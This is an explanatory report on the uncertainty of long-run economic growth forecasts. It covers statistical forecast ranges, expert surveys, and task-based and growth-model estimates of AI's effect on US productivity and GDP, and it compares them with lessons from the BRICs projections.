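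The width of these ranges depends partly on judgement. The data contain very little information about how much the growth rate of f drifts, so Müller and colleagues had to assume a plausible amount. Halving the assumed drift narrows the hundred-year range for f from 0.9–2.7% to 1.3–2.6%, while increasing it by half widens the range to 0.5–2.9%.

Using data from many countries helps more than using data from one. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, had already shown how to calculate ranges from a single series, such as US income per head. But when Müller, Stock and Watson ran their own model on one country's data at a time, most of the ranges became much wider. The central projections also became less believable. In one, South Korea was more than six times as rich as the United States after a century.

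### Checking the ranges against history

Economists can test a hundred-year range without waiting a century by running the same model on data that stops at an earlier date. If the ranges are right, the outcomes for about a quarter of countries should fall in each quarter of their predicted distributions. Müller and colleagues ran this test for c, each country's position relative to the rich countries.

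| Data up to | Years ahead | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 20 | 57% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| 1977 | 40 | 46% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| 1987 | 20 | 30% | 31% | 22% | 17% |
| 1987 | 30 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 19% |
| 1997 | 20 | 12% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The predictions from 1977 were too optimistic, since more than half of countries landed in the lowest quarter of the predicted distribution after twenty years. Many poor countries suffered debt crises in the 1980s and fell further behind. The predictions from 1987 did well. Those from 1997 were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic, which fits the evidence that poor countries started catching up in the 1990s.

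The 57% result for 1977 is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because countries that share a crisis don't provide independent tests. But Müller and colleagues allowed for this and still calculated only about a 1% chance of a mismatch that large if the model was right. The test provides much less evidence about f, because there is only one f and the six forecasts of it overlap.

Lunsford and West (2021) ran a more direct test in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, using several fairly simple statistical models to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They counted how often growth in income per head fell inside ranges that should contain it 68% of the time. For several of the models, growth fell inside the range about that often in the median country. The best-performing models now project US growth of 1.5% a year, with a range of 0.7% to 2.3%,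 according to *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, NBER's summary of the study.

This is encouraging evidence that economists can get the width of a range about right even when they can't predict growth itself. But researchers design these models after seeing the whole history, so the tests are easier than real forecasting.

### Asking economists for their ranges

The other approach is to ask experts how uncertain they are. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus surveyed growth economists and compared their answers with a statistical forecast. ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects* reports that 16 experts took part. They gave forecasts for the world, the US, China, and high-, middle- and low-income countries over 2010–50 and 2010–2100.

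The survey asked each expert for five percentiles of future growth instead of a single rate. The 10th percentile, for example, is the rate that the expert thinks growth has only a 10% chance of falling below. The final estimate was that world income per head would grow 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the central rate, average income in 2100 would be 6.5 times its 2010 level. It would be about 2.4 times that level if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times if growth were one standard deviation higher.

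*Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2015) presented earlier results from the first 11 experts, whose central estimates ranged from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. One expert was confident enough to give a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, which implies a two-in-three chance that world growth would average between roughly 2.2% and 2.5% a year over ninety years.

The experts' combined range was probably too narrow. Christensen averaged their percentiles, which gave a standard deviation of 1.15 points, about the same as the average expert's. Averaging percentiles leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. If each of the 11 experts is equally likely to be right, the standard deviation should be about 1.6 points.

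Even the narrower range was wider than most climate researchers assumed. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that carbon concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard climate scenario, because growth could be much faster than in such scenarios. That figure may be too high. Many experts in a later survey by Rennert and colleagues thought clean-energy breakthroughs would cut emissions dramatically, so very fast growth might come with lower emissions.

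Rennert and colleagues interviewed ten economists, including Lant Pritchett, for about two hours each. They also tested how well the economists judged their own uncertainty, using 11 questions with known answers. If an economist judges uncertainty well, about 90% of the answers should fall within their 90% ranges. Nine economists took the test and six passed, whereas three quarters of the experts in 49 earlier studies on many subjects would have failed.

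These experts were asked about income per head in the OECD countries. Their combined range was narrower than the one from Müller and colleagues' model and had a lower centre. They thought long-run average growth above 4% or slightly below zero was very unlikely.

The two surveys therefore point to different gaps in the standard scenarios. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus worried that growth could be faster than the scenarios allowed. Rennert (2021), presenting the later results, noted that the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which climate researchers use as alternative futures, did not fully cover the low end. A forecaster who publishes a few scenarios without probabilities can easily leave out either end of the range.

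### What if the future has no precedent?

One objection to the statistical ranges is that they can only reflect the kinds of events in the data. The period from 1900 to 2017 includes two world wars, the Great Depression and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but not a nuclear war, or a technology such as AI raising growth in the richest countries to several times its usual rate.

This objection is weak for the BRICs. Brazil and Russia suffered familiar kinds of shocks, and a range based on ordinary past decades was wide enough to include both countries' outcomes.

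This objection is much stronger against ranges for the next fifty or hundred years. One reply is to ask experts, who can consider events that have never happened. Some of the widest ranges in Rennert and colleagues' survey came from economists who considered such events. The experts most often named climate change as a possible cause of very low growth and rapid technological progress as a possible cause of very high growth.

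But surveys only partly solve the problem. The combined expert range was still narrower than the purely statistical one. Rennert and colleagues also left out one expert's answers because they included civilisation-ending events, which were outside the survey's scope and heavily distorted the average. That was sensible for estimating the cost of carbon emissions, but it means the published range doesn't cover every future the experts considered possible.

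It is better to treat the historical range as a minimum and estimate the probability of unprecedented change separately. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a change that would push growth outside the historical range. A range that covers 90% of outcomes without such a change then covers only 81% of all outcomes (0.9 × 0.9), and the forecaster should report the lower figure.

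## How are forecasts of AI-driven growth made?

Economists forecast AI's effect on the US economy by adding up the savings on individual tasks, modeling the whole economy, or asking experts. Their forecasts range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year. As with the BRICs projections, a few assumptions account for most of the spread.

### Adding up the tasks

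The simplest method treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a complaint. If AI makes a task cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by that saving times the task's share of total costs. Adding up all the tasks gives:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, TFP would rise by 1%.

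The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 inputs appear in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. He assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, so AI would automate tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

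Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of an early generation of AI. The 27% is the average result of two 2023 experiments, one on writing tasks and one on customer support, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision.

In the same year Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. The newest estimates of this kind are the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic.

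| | Tasks AI could affect | Share of these done with AI | Cost saving | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
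| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

(In the last three rows, multiplying across gives slightly too little, because Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms.)

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's because they made three higher assumptions, and the differences multiply. They assumed that AI could affect three times as many tasks, that firms would use it on about twice the share of those tasks, and that it would save 50% more on each one.

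Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios and assign no probabilities to them. All three start from estimates of AI use in mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14% of tasks and people used it for those tasks about 10% of the time, so it was used in roughly 1.4% of the economy's work. That share has to reach 4% by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one.

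With the 2026 figures, the formula gives a TFP gain of only about 0.3% so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also found small effects on aggregate productivity.

### Which productivity?

Some published estimates look further apart than they are because some measure total factor productivity (TFP) and others measure output per worker. When work becomes more productive, firms also invest in more equipment, which raises output per worker further. In the long run, output per worker rises by roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.07 points implies a gain of about 0.1 points in output per worker.

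The next table puts several estimates on this basis. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures from the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The Canadian bank BMO reports the private-sector and Anthropic figures, and Korinek and colleagues report the Goldman Sachs figure.

| Estimate | Extra growth in output per worker, points a year |
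|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024), converted | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton (2025), average to 2035 | about 0.15 |
| Most private-sector economists | 0.1–0.3 |
| OECD (2025), for highly exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 |
| Anthropic (early 2026) | 1.0–1.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024), converted | 1.1 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | about 1.5 |
| Anthropic (November 2025) | 1.8 |

Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could automate about a quarter of American work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs. Its figure is high partly because it covers the ten years after AI comes into wide use, which leaves out the slow years of adoption. The growth forecasts the bank made later in 2023 included those years, and in them AI adds only 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034.

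Anthropic's estimates fell by at least a third within a few months. BMO also points out that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic numbers.

An earlier OECD study estimated a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. It modelled each industry separately and found that industries with little use for AI would limit the total gain.

GDP can rise by considerably more than TFP, as the results of Korinek and colleagues show.

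| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, about 3 points of the GDP gain come from total factor productivity and more than 5 from the larger capital stock, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The forecast therefore also depends on how quickly firms can build data centres and other equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that firms invest much more when returns rise, and say that this adds more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply.

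Official short-term forecasts treat AI partly as a source of demand for chips and data centres. In October 2026 the IMF projected US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, assuming that the boom in AI demand would moderate (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

### How growth could feed on itself

In the task formula, AI raises the level of output once, and growth returns to its old rate after the savings have spread through the economy. Growth models allow for a larger effect, because AI could also help produce more machines and technology.

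If machines could do all the work, doubling the number of machines would double output, and the diminishing returns that slowed Soviet growth would disappear. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) shows that a slightly extended textbook model is enough to produce a growth explosion under this assumption.

Suppose an economy has capital worth 3.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. To grow 2% a year, it has to invest 24.5% of its output. Now suppose machines do all the work, and better technology doubles what each machine produces. The same investment rate then adds 14% to the capital stock each year instead of 7%. After subtracting the 5% that wears out, the economy grows 9% a year, and it keeps growing at that rate without further improvement in technology. If technology doubles output per machine again, growth rises to 23%.

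AI could also speed up technology itself by doing research. The obstacle is that new ideas become harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which implies this rule:

Growth of technology = constant × research input ÷ (level of technology)^3.1

Each time technology doubles, research input has to rise about 8.6-fold to keep technology growing at the same rate. A country can't multiply its scientists that quickly, but it might be able to run that many more copies of an AI researcher. Better technology would then raise output, which would pay for more AI researchers to improve technology further. Growth accelerates if each 1% improvement in technology raises research input by more than 3.1%.

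Several models include one or both of these loops. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, investors pay for computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Tom Davidson (2021) examined whether world growth could rise about tenfold, to 30% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024) estimated that if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, the odds of explosive growth by 2100 are roughly 50%. Karger and colleagues summarise both studies.

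Korinek and colleagues found that the research loop adds almost nothing by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, technology from research is only 0.6% more advanced than it would be without AI. In their model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so when AI raises GDP by a third, it raises research spending by a third. This lifts the growth rate of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, an increase that takes decades to have a large effect.

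This result depends heavily on the assumption that new ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI. The model therefore leaves out the feedback loop that worries and excites people most, in which AI builds better AI. Instead, the economists choose the pace of AI progress for each scenario. They call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer made the same criticism, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

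The extreme scenario instead reaches 15.4% growth because AI's share of the economy's work rises about twentyfold in three and a half years, and firms install a great deal of equipment to make this possible. This is mostly a one-time gain. Only about 62% of work counts as cognitive in the model, so AI's share could double just once more. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which could extend the boom to physical work.

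### Why the hardest tasks matter most

AI can make some tasks almost free without making the whole economy much richer. If architects could design houses at no cost, somebody would still have to lay the bricks. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve most slowly limit total output.

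Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5. Suppose AI multiplies productivity by x in tasks that make up 30% of the economy, and the amount of other work stays the same. Output compared with today's is then:

Output = 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ x + 0.7)

If x is 2, output rises by 18%. If x is infinite, the first term disappears and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times its original level. Unlimited productivity in almost a third of the economy therefore raises total output by only 43%.

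But the 43% figure holds only if the people and machines AI replaces do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, those tasks also expand by 43%, and total output roughly doubles.

| Productivity in the AI tasks | Output gain if other work stays the same | Output gain if freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 18% | 20% |
| 10 times as high | 37% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 43% | 104% |

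The first column of gains is closer to what happens while displaced workers are still looking for jobs, and the second is closer to what should happen in the long run. A gain of 104% would add almost 5 percentage points to annual growth if it arrived over 15 years, and about 2.4 points if it arrived over 30. Output can therefore grow very fast for a while even if there is a fixed limit on how high it can go.

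The limit on output also rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. If the freed workers and machines move to the rest of the economy, unlimited productivity in half of the economy makes output 4 times as large, and unlimited productivity in 90% of it makes output 100 times as large. Two forecasters may agree about the next few years even if one thinks AI will eventually do 90% of tasks and the other thinks it will do all of them, but only the second forecast has no limit on output.

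Models in a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones allow for runaway growth if AI automates enough of production and research. If it doesn't, essential tasks can hold growth down, but they do so strongly only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, unlimited productivity in any group of tasks makes output unlimited too. Economists disagree about the elasticity's value. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates on both sides of 1, while Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) assume a value below 0.5.

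### Is double-digit growth likely?

Moll and Imas think that US growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively. They suggest thinking first about how rich a country will be, then working out the growth rate that implies. For an economy to double in 15 years, it has to grow 4.7% a year. To become 10 times as large in that time, it has to grow 16.6% a year, which would make it 100 times as large after 30 years.

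They argue that double-digit growth requires five things:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition applies the bottleneck argument to demand. If software becomes nearly free, people may spend the savings on nursing, restaurants and land, where AI has less effect.

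The five conditions may not all be necessary. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any gain from faster research, which seems to contradict the fifth condition. But Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so the condition may be implicit in the model's inputs. Some reviewers thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

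Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet is much safer than their argument.

They suggest growth of 4–5%, about twice the recent US rate, as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this isn't a forecast. The main sceptics of double-digit growth are therefore much more optimistic than most economists, according to surveys.

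### What experts expect

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events, and 401 members of the public. They mostly report the AI company workers and policy researchers together as AI experts.

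Respondents first gave the chances of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as humans.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and cuts years of research to months or days.

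The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The superforecasters put the chance of rapid progress at 13% and the public at 18%.

The respondents then forecast growth, both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress. The table shows the median for each group.

| US growth a year | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
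| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are a little higher than official and private baselines, which are typically 2.0% for the next few years and 1.7% in the long run. The economists also expected TFP growth to rise from 1.0% a year in 2025 to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. If AI causes all of that increase, it adds more than Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points but less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

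Growth of 3.5% would be unusually fast for the US today, but the economy grew about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. At the economists' forecast rates, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. The typical economist was very unsure about growth in this scenario, giving an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7% in the late 2040s.

The surveyed economists expected machines that outperform humans at most tasks to add only about one percentage point to growth. Their most common explanation was that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also lists trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips as reasons.

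Another reason is that the economists expect many people to stop working. In their rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. By a rough calculation, this alone lowers annual GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, so output per worker grows faster than the headline figure suggests.

The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of these obstacles. Some also doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

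The survey has two weaknesses that could have made the answers too conservative. Only about 3% of invited experts completed it, and two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known names. The researchers adjusted the results for experience and location, but this can't correct for a lack of interest in the subject. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them.

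### Why experts disagree

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has collected AI growth forecasts, argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
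| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagree far more about how a given level of AI would affect the economy than about how likely AI is to reach that level. Above all, each economist is unsure of their own forecast.

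The economists' median forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0% growth with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probability of each scenario gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28%, and lowering the chance of slow progress by the same amount, would add only 0.2 percentage points to the average. But if rapid progress meant 15% growth instead of 3.3%, the average would rise to about 4.1% even with the chance of rapid progress still at 14%.

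This doesn't fully refute Cunningham. Most of those surveyed expected similar growth in every scenario, so disagreement about which scenario was likely could have little effect on their growth forecasts. The rapid scenario is also so broad that one respondent may imagine AI that barely surpasses humans and another may imagine AI that improves itself every month, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem but think its effect was small, because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar kinds of AI.

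Newer surveys suggest that views about AI are changing faster than views about growth. In February 2026, a separate panel thought rapid progress was more likely than respondents to the main survey did, but made similar economic forecasts. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (October 2026) reported a Forecasting Research Institute finding that roughly four in five people in every group expected the world to change little between 2026 and late 2030. The headline's $44 trillion is close to the $44.4 trillion in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

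The way a survey asks about growth can also change the answer. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs to their model, such as what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. According to Anthropic, when they put the median answers into the model, 2030 GDP came out about 10% higher than it would be without AI, which would add more than two percentage points a year to growth. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth to 2030, the median answer was 2.4% a year, the same as the recent rate.

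The two surveys took place months apart, and Korinek and colleagues filled in the remaining inputs from their substantial scenario, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large. People may not realise how quickly moderate assumptions compound, or they may allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

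## Which past errors are likely to recur in AI growth forecasts?

Most errors in the BRICs projections have a counterpart in AI growth forecasts. Forecasters are again drawing long-run conclusions during a boom, relying on numbers that nobody has measured well, and publishing scenarios without probabilities. It is less clear whether AI growth forecasts are too high overall, because recent forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too low and the BRICs record provides little evidence about growth in the country at the technological frontier.

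### What the latest US data show

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. This means the economy grew about 1.1% in those three months, which would add up to 4.3% if the pace lasted a year. The bureau's first estimate of the annual rate was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software.

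Quarterly growth varies a lot. It was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, but *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter.

Productivity has also picked up. The table gives growth in output per hour outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
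| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

The rate since 2019 is well above that of the previous twelve years but almost the same as the average since 1947.

Economists attribute little of the pickup to AI. Carollo and colleagues think it mostly has causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour is now roughly 5% higher than it would have been at the 2007–19 growth rate, so on Furman's estimate AI accounts for about a tenth of that gain.

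An effect that small is hard to see in the data. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of the quarter's productivity growth, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised by 1.3 points. That revision changed the level of output per hour by about 0.3%, which is more than half of AI's total estimated contribution over nearly seven years.

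Some of the measured growth may also come from firms working their staff and machines harder. Frey (2026) points out in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that labour productivity grew just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025 on a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect.

The effect of AI investment on GDP depends on where the equipment comes from. Goldman Sachs puts US investment related to AI at about $600 billion a year, nearly 2% of GDP, but estimates that it has added only about 0.1 percentage points to growth (方, 2026, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*). Most of the money buys imported chips and servers, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If AI investment rises by $200 billion in a year and $170 billion of the increase goes on imports, GDP rises by $30 billion, or about 0.1%.

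PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported a far larger estimate in August. If the economy grows about 2% a year, a third of that growth is about 0.7 percentage points. The estimates probably differ in how they treat imports and indirect effects, such as extra spending by people whose shares have risen. Neither estimate measures how much more productive AI has made American workers.

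### Raising the trend during a boom

Goldman Sachs raised its projections for Brazil and Russia in 2011, just before their growth collapsed. Forecasters could now make a similar mistake with American productivity. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that growth projections increasingly treat gains from AI as already material. That optimism rests largely on one comparison between productivity growth of 1.3% a year in 2013–19 and 2.4% since 2022.

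If a forecaster treats all of that increase as permanent, projected output per hour is 24% higher after twenty years. Adding a separate AI effect could count the same gains twice, because the new trend already includes whatever AI has contributed.

Computers produced a similar boom. Frey notes that US output per hour grew about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then slowed. A forecast that extended the 3% rate from 2000 to 2019 would have overestimated output per hour by about a fifth, even though computers and the internet kept improving.

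LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which reports on a panel that answers monthly questions about AI, found that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. This may be a sensible response to evidence. AI models don't lose abilities they have gained, whereas the commodity prices that Brazil's boom relied on could fall again. Investment and share prices can also fall, so a growth forecast that relies on them is more likely to repeat the 2011 error than one that relies on what AI can already do.

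Most economists have barely raised their growth forecasts. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the idea of 10% growth. His forecast is close to the current rate, so it only requires the recent pickup to last.

### One number that decides the result

The most important uncertain number in the 2003 BRICs model was the speed at which poor countries catch up with rich ones. Cutting China's catch-up speed by a third lowered its projected 2050 GDP in dollars by 39%.

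Task-based AI forecasts multiply several uncertain numbers, so halving the assumed share of tasks that firms hand to AI also halves the forecast productivity gain. These forecasts may also need to include the share of savings on individual tasks that reaches the whole economy. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) argued that gains on single tasks don't automatically raise measured productivity or wages, because adoption is uneven and firms also have to invest in other things. If only 70% of the savings reach the whole economy, Daron Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year TFP gain falls from 0.66% to 0.46%.

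Forecasts in which AI improves itself are much more sensitive. Suppose AI becomes 10% better at research, and each improvement leads to a further one that is a fixed fraction of its size. If the fraction is 0.5, the 10% gain leads to another 5%, then 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%. The general formula is:

Total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − feedback fraction)

| Feedback fraction | Total gain from a first gain of 10% |
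|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Overestimating the fraction by 0.1 hardly matters if the true value is 0.4, but it doubles the forecast if the true value is 0.8. Nobody has measured this fraction to within 0.1, and it probably changes as AI takes over more of the research.

The BRICs model partly corrected for errors in a poorly known number, because a country that caught up slowly got a larger boost later. Feedback in AI research would compound such errors, because slower progress now means less help from AI with the next round of research. Relying on one poorly known number is therefore likely to cause larger errors in AI growth forecasts, which could be too high or too low.

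### Conditions that turn into predictions

Goldman Sachs's 2003 paper projected what would happen if the BRICs kept sound policies, but gave no probability that they would. Korinek and colleagues also gave no probabilities for their three AI scenarios, and at least one headline has already used a figure close to the one in their extreme scenario.

AI forecasters have improved on the BRICs paper by using conditions that are easier to check. The paper's projections assumed sound policy, and it was hard to tell whether a country had met that condition without looking at its growth. The scenarios in Karger and colleagues' survey describe abilities that someone can test directly. Respondents were also asked for the probability of each scenario.

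It is harder to check whether firms have adopted AI properly. According to 冯, Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have seen little benefit so far. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have found good uses and become much more productive.

Furman expects the struggling firms to recover. Economists call this pattern, an initial dip followed by a rise, a J-curve. A recovery is plausible, but if a dip can come first, weak productivity growth is consistent with AI having either little effect or a large effect later. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a forecast should say in advance when the dip will end.

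The lack of probabilities probably biased the BRICs projections upward and biases AI forecasts downward. The BRICs baseline assumed that most things would go right, so the average outcome was likely to be lower, whereas most AI baselines assume that little will change, which leaves more room for growth to exceed them. If a forecaster gives Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario a 60% chance, the substantial one 30% and the extreme one 10%, the most likely outcome is that AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, but the average is 6.7%.

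That calculation also leaves something out, because none of the three scenarios includes a crash in AI investment.

### Shocks that hit everything at once

Investing in all four BRICs spread risk less than it seemed to, because falling commodity prices hurt Brazil and Russia together. AI forecasts rely even more on a few shared inputs. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a handful of American companies pay for most of the data centres. If a war or blockade cut off the chips, new models would arrive later, AI services would cost more, and firms in every country would adopt them more slowly.

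If the share of tasks AI can do turns out 20% lower than expected, the task formula gives a gain 20% smaller. If a chip shortage also lowers firms' use of AI and the saving on each task by 20% each, the gain is almost halved (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51).

New regulation could have a similar effect. A rule that delayed the release of stronger models would lower the share of tasks AI can do for every firm at once, although it might also prevent an accident that would lead to much tighter rules.

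Policymakers discuss an investment slump more than any other shock. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh warned in November that expected returns on AI could decline and share prices could fall, "leading to an economic slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*).

A fall in AI investment might do less direct damage to GDP than the size of the investment suggests, because companies would also import fewer chips, which would offset much of the lost spending in the GDP figures. A fall in the stock market may matter more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's estimate that gains in AI shares raised consumer spending over the past year by an amount equal to 0.25% of GDP, more than twice the 0.1 points the bank attributes to AI investment.

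The boom also affects companies that have nothing to do with AI. Long-term interest rates in rich countries have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026, which Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, attributes partly to borrowing for AI. He estimates that the increase will eventually lower GDP by 0.6% if it lasts. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised prices for memory chips and other inputs enough to push up overall inflation. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, has also warned that AI investment is adding to inflation pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026).

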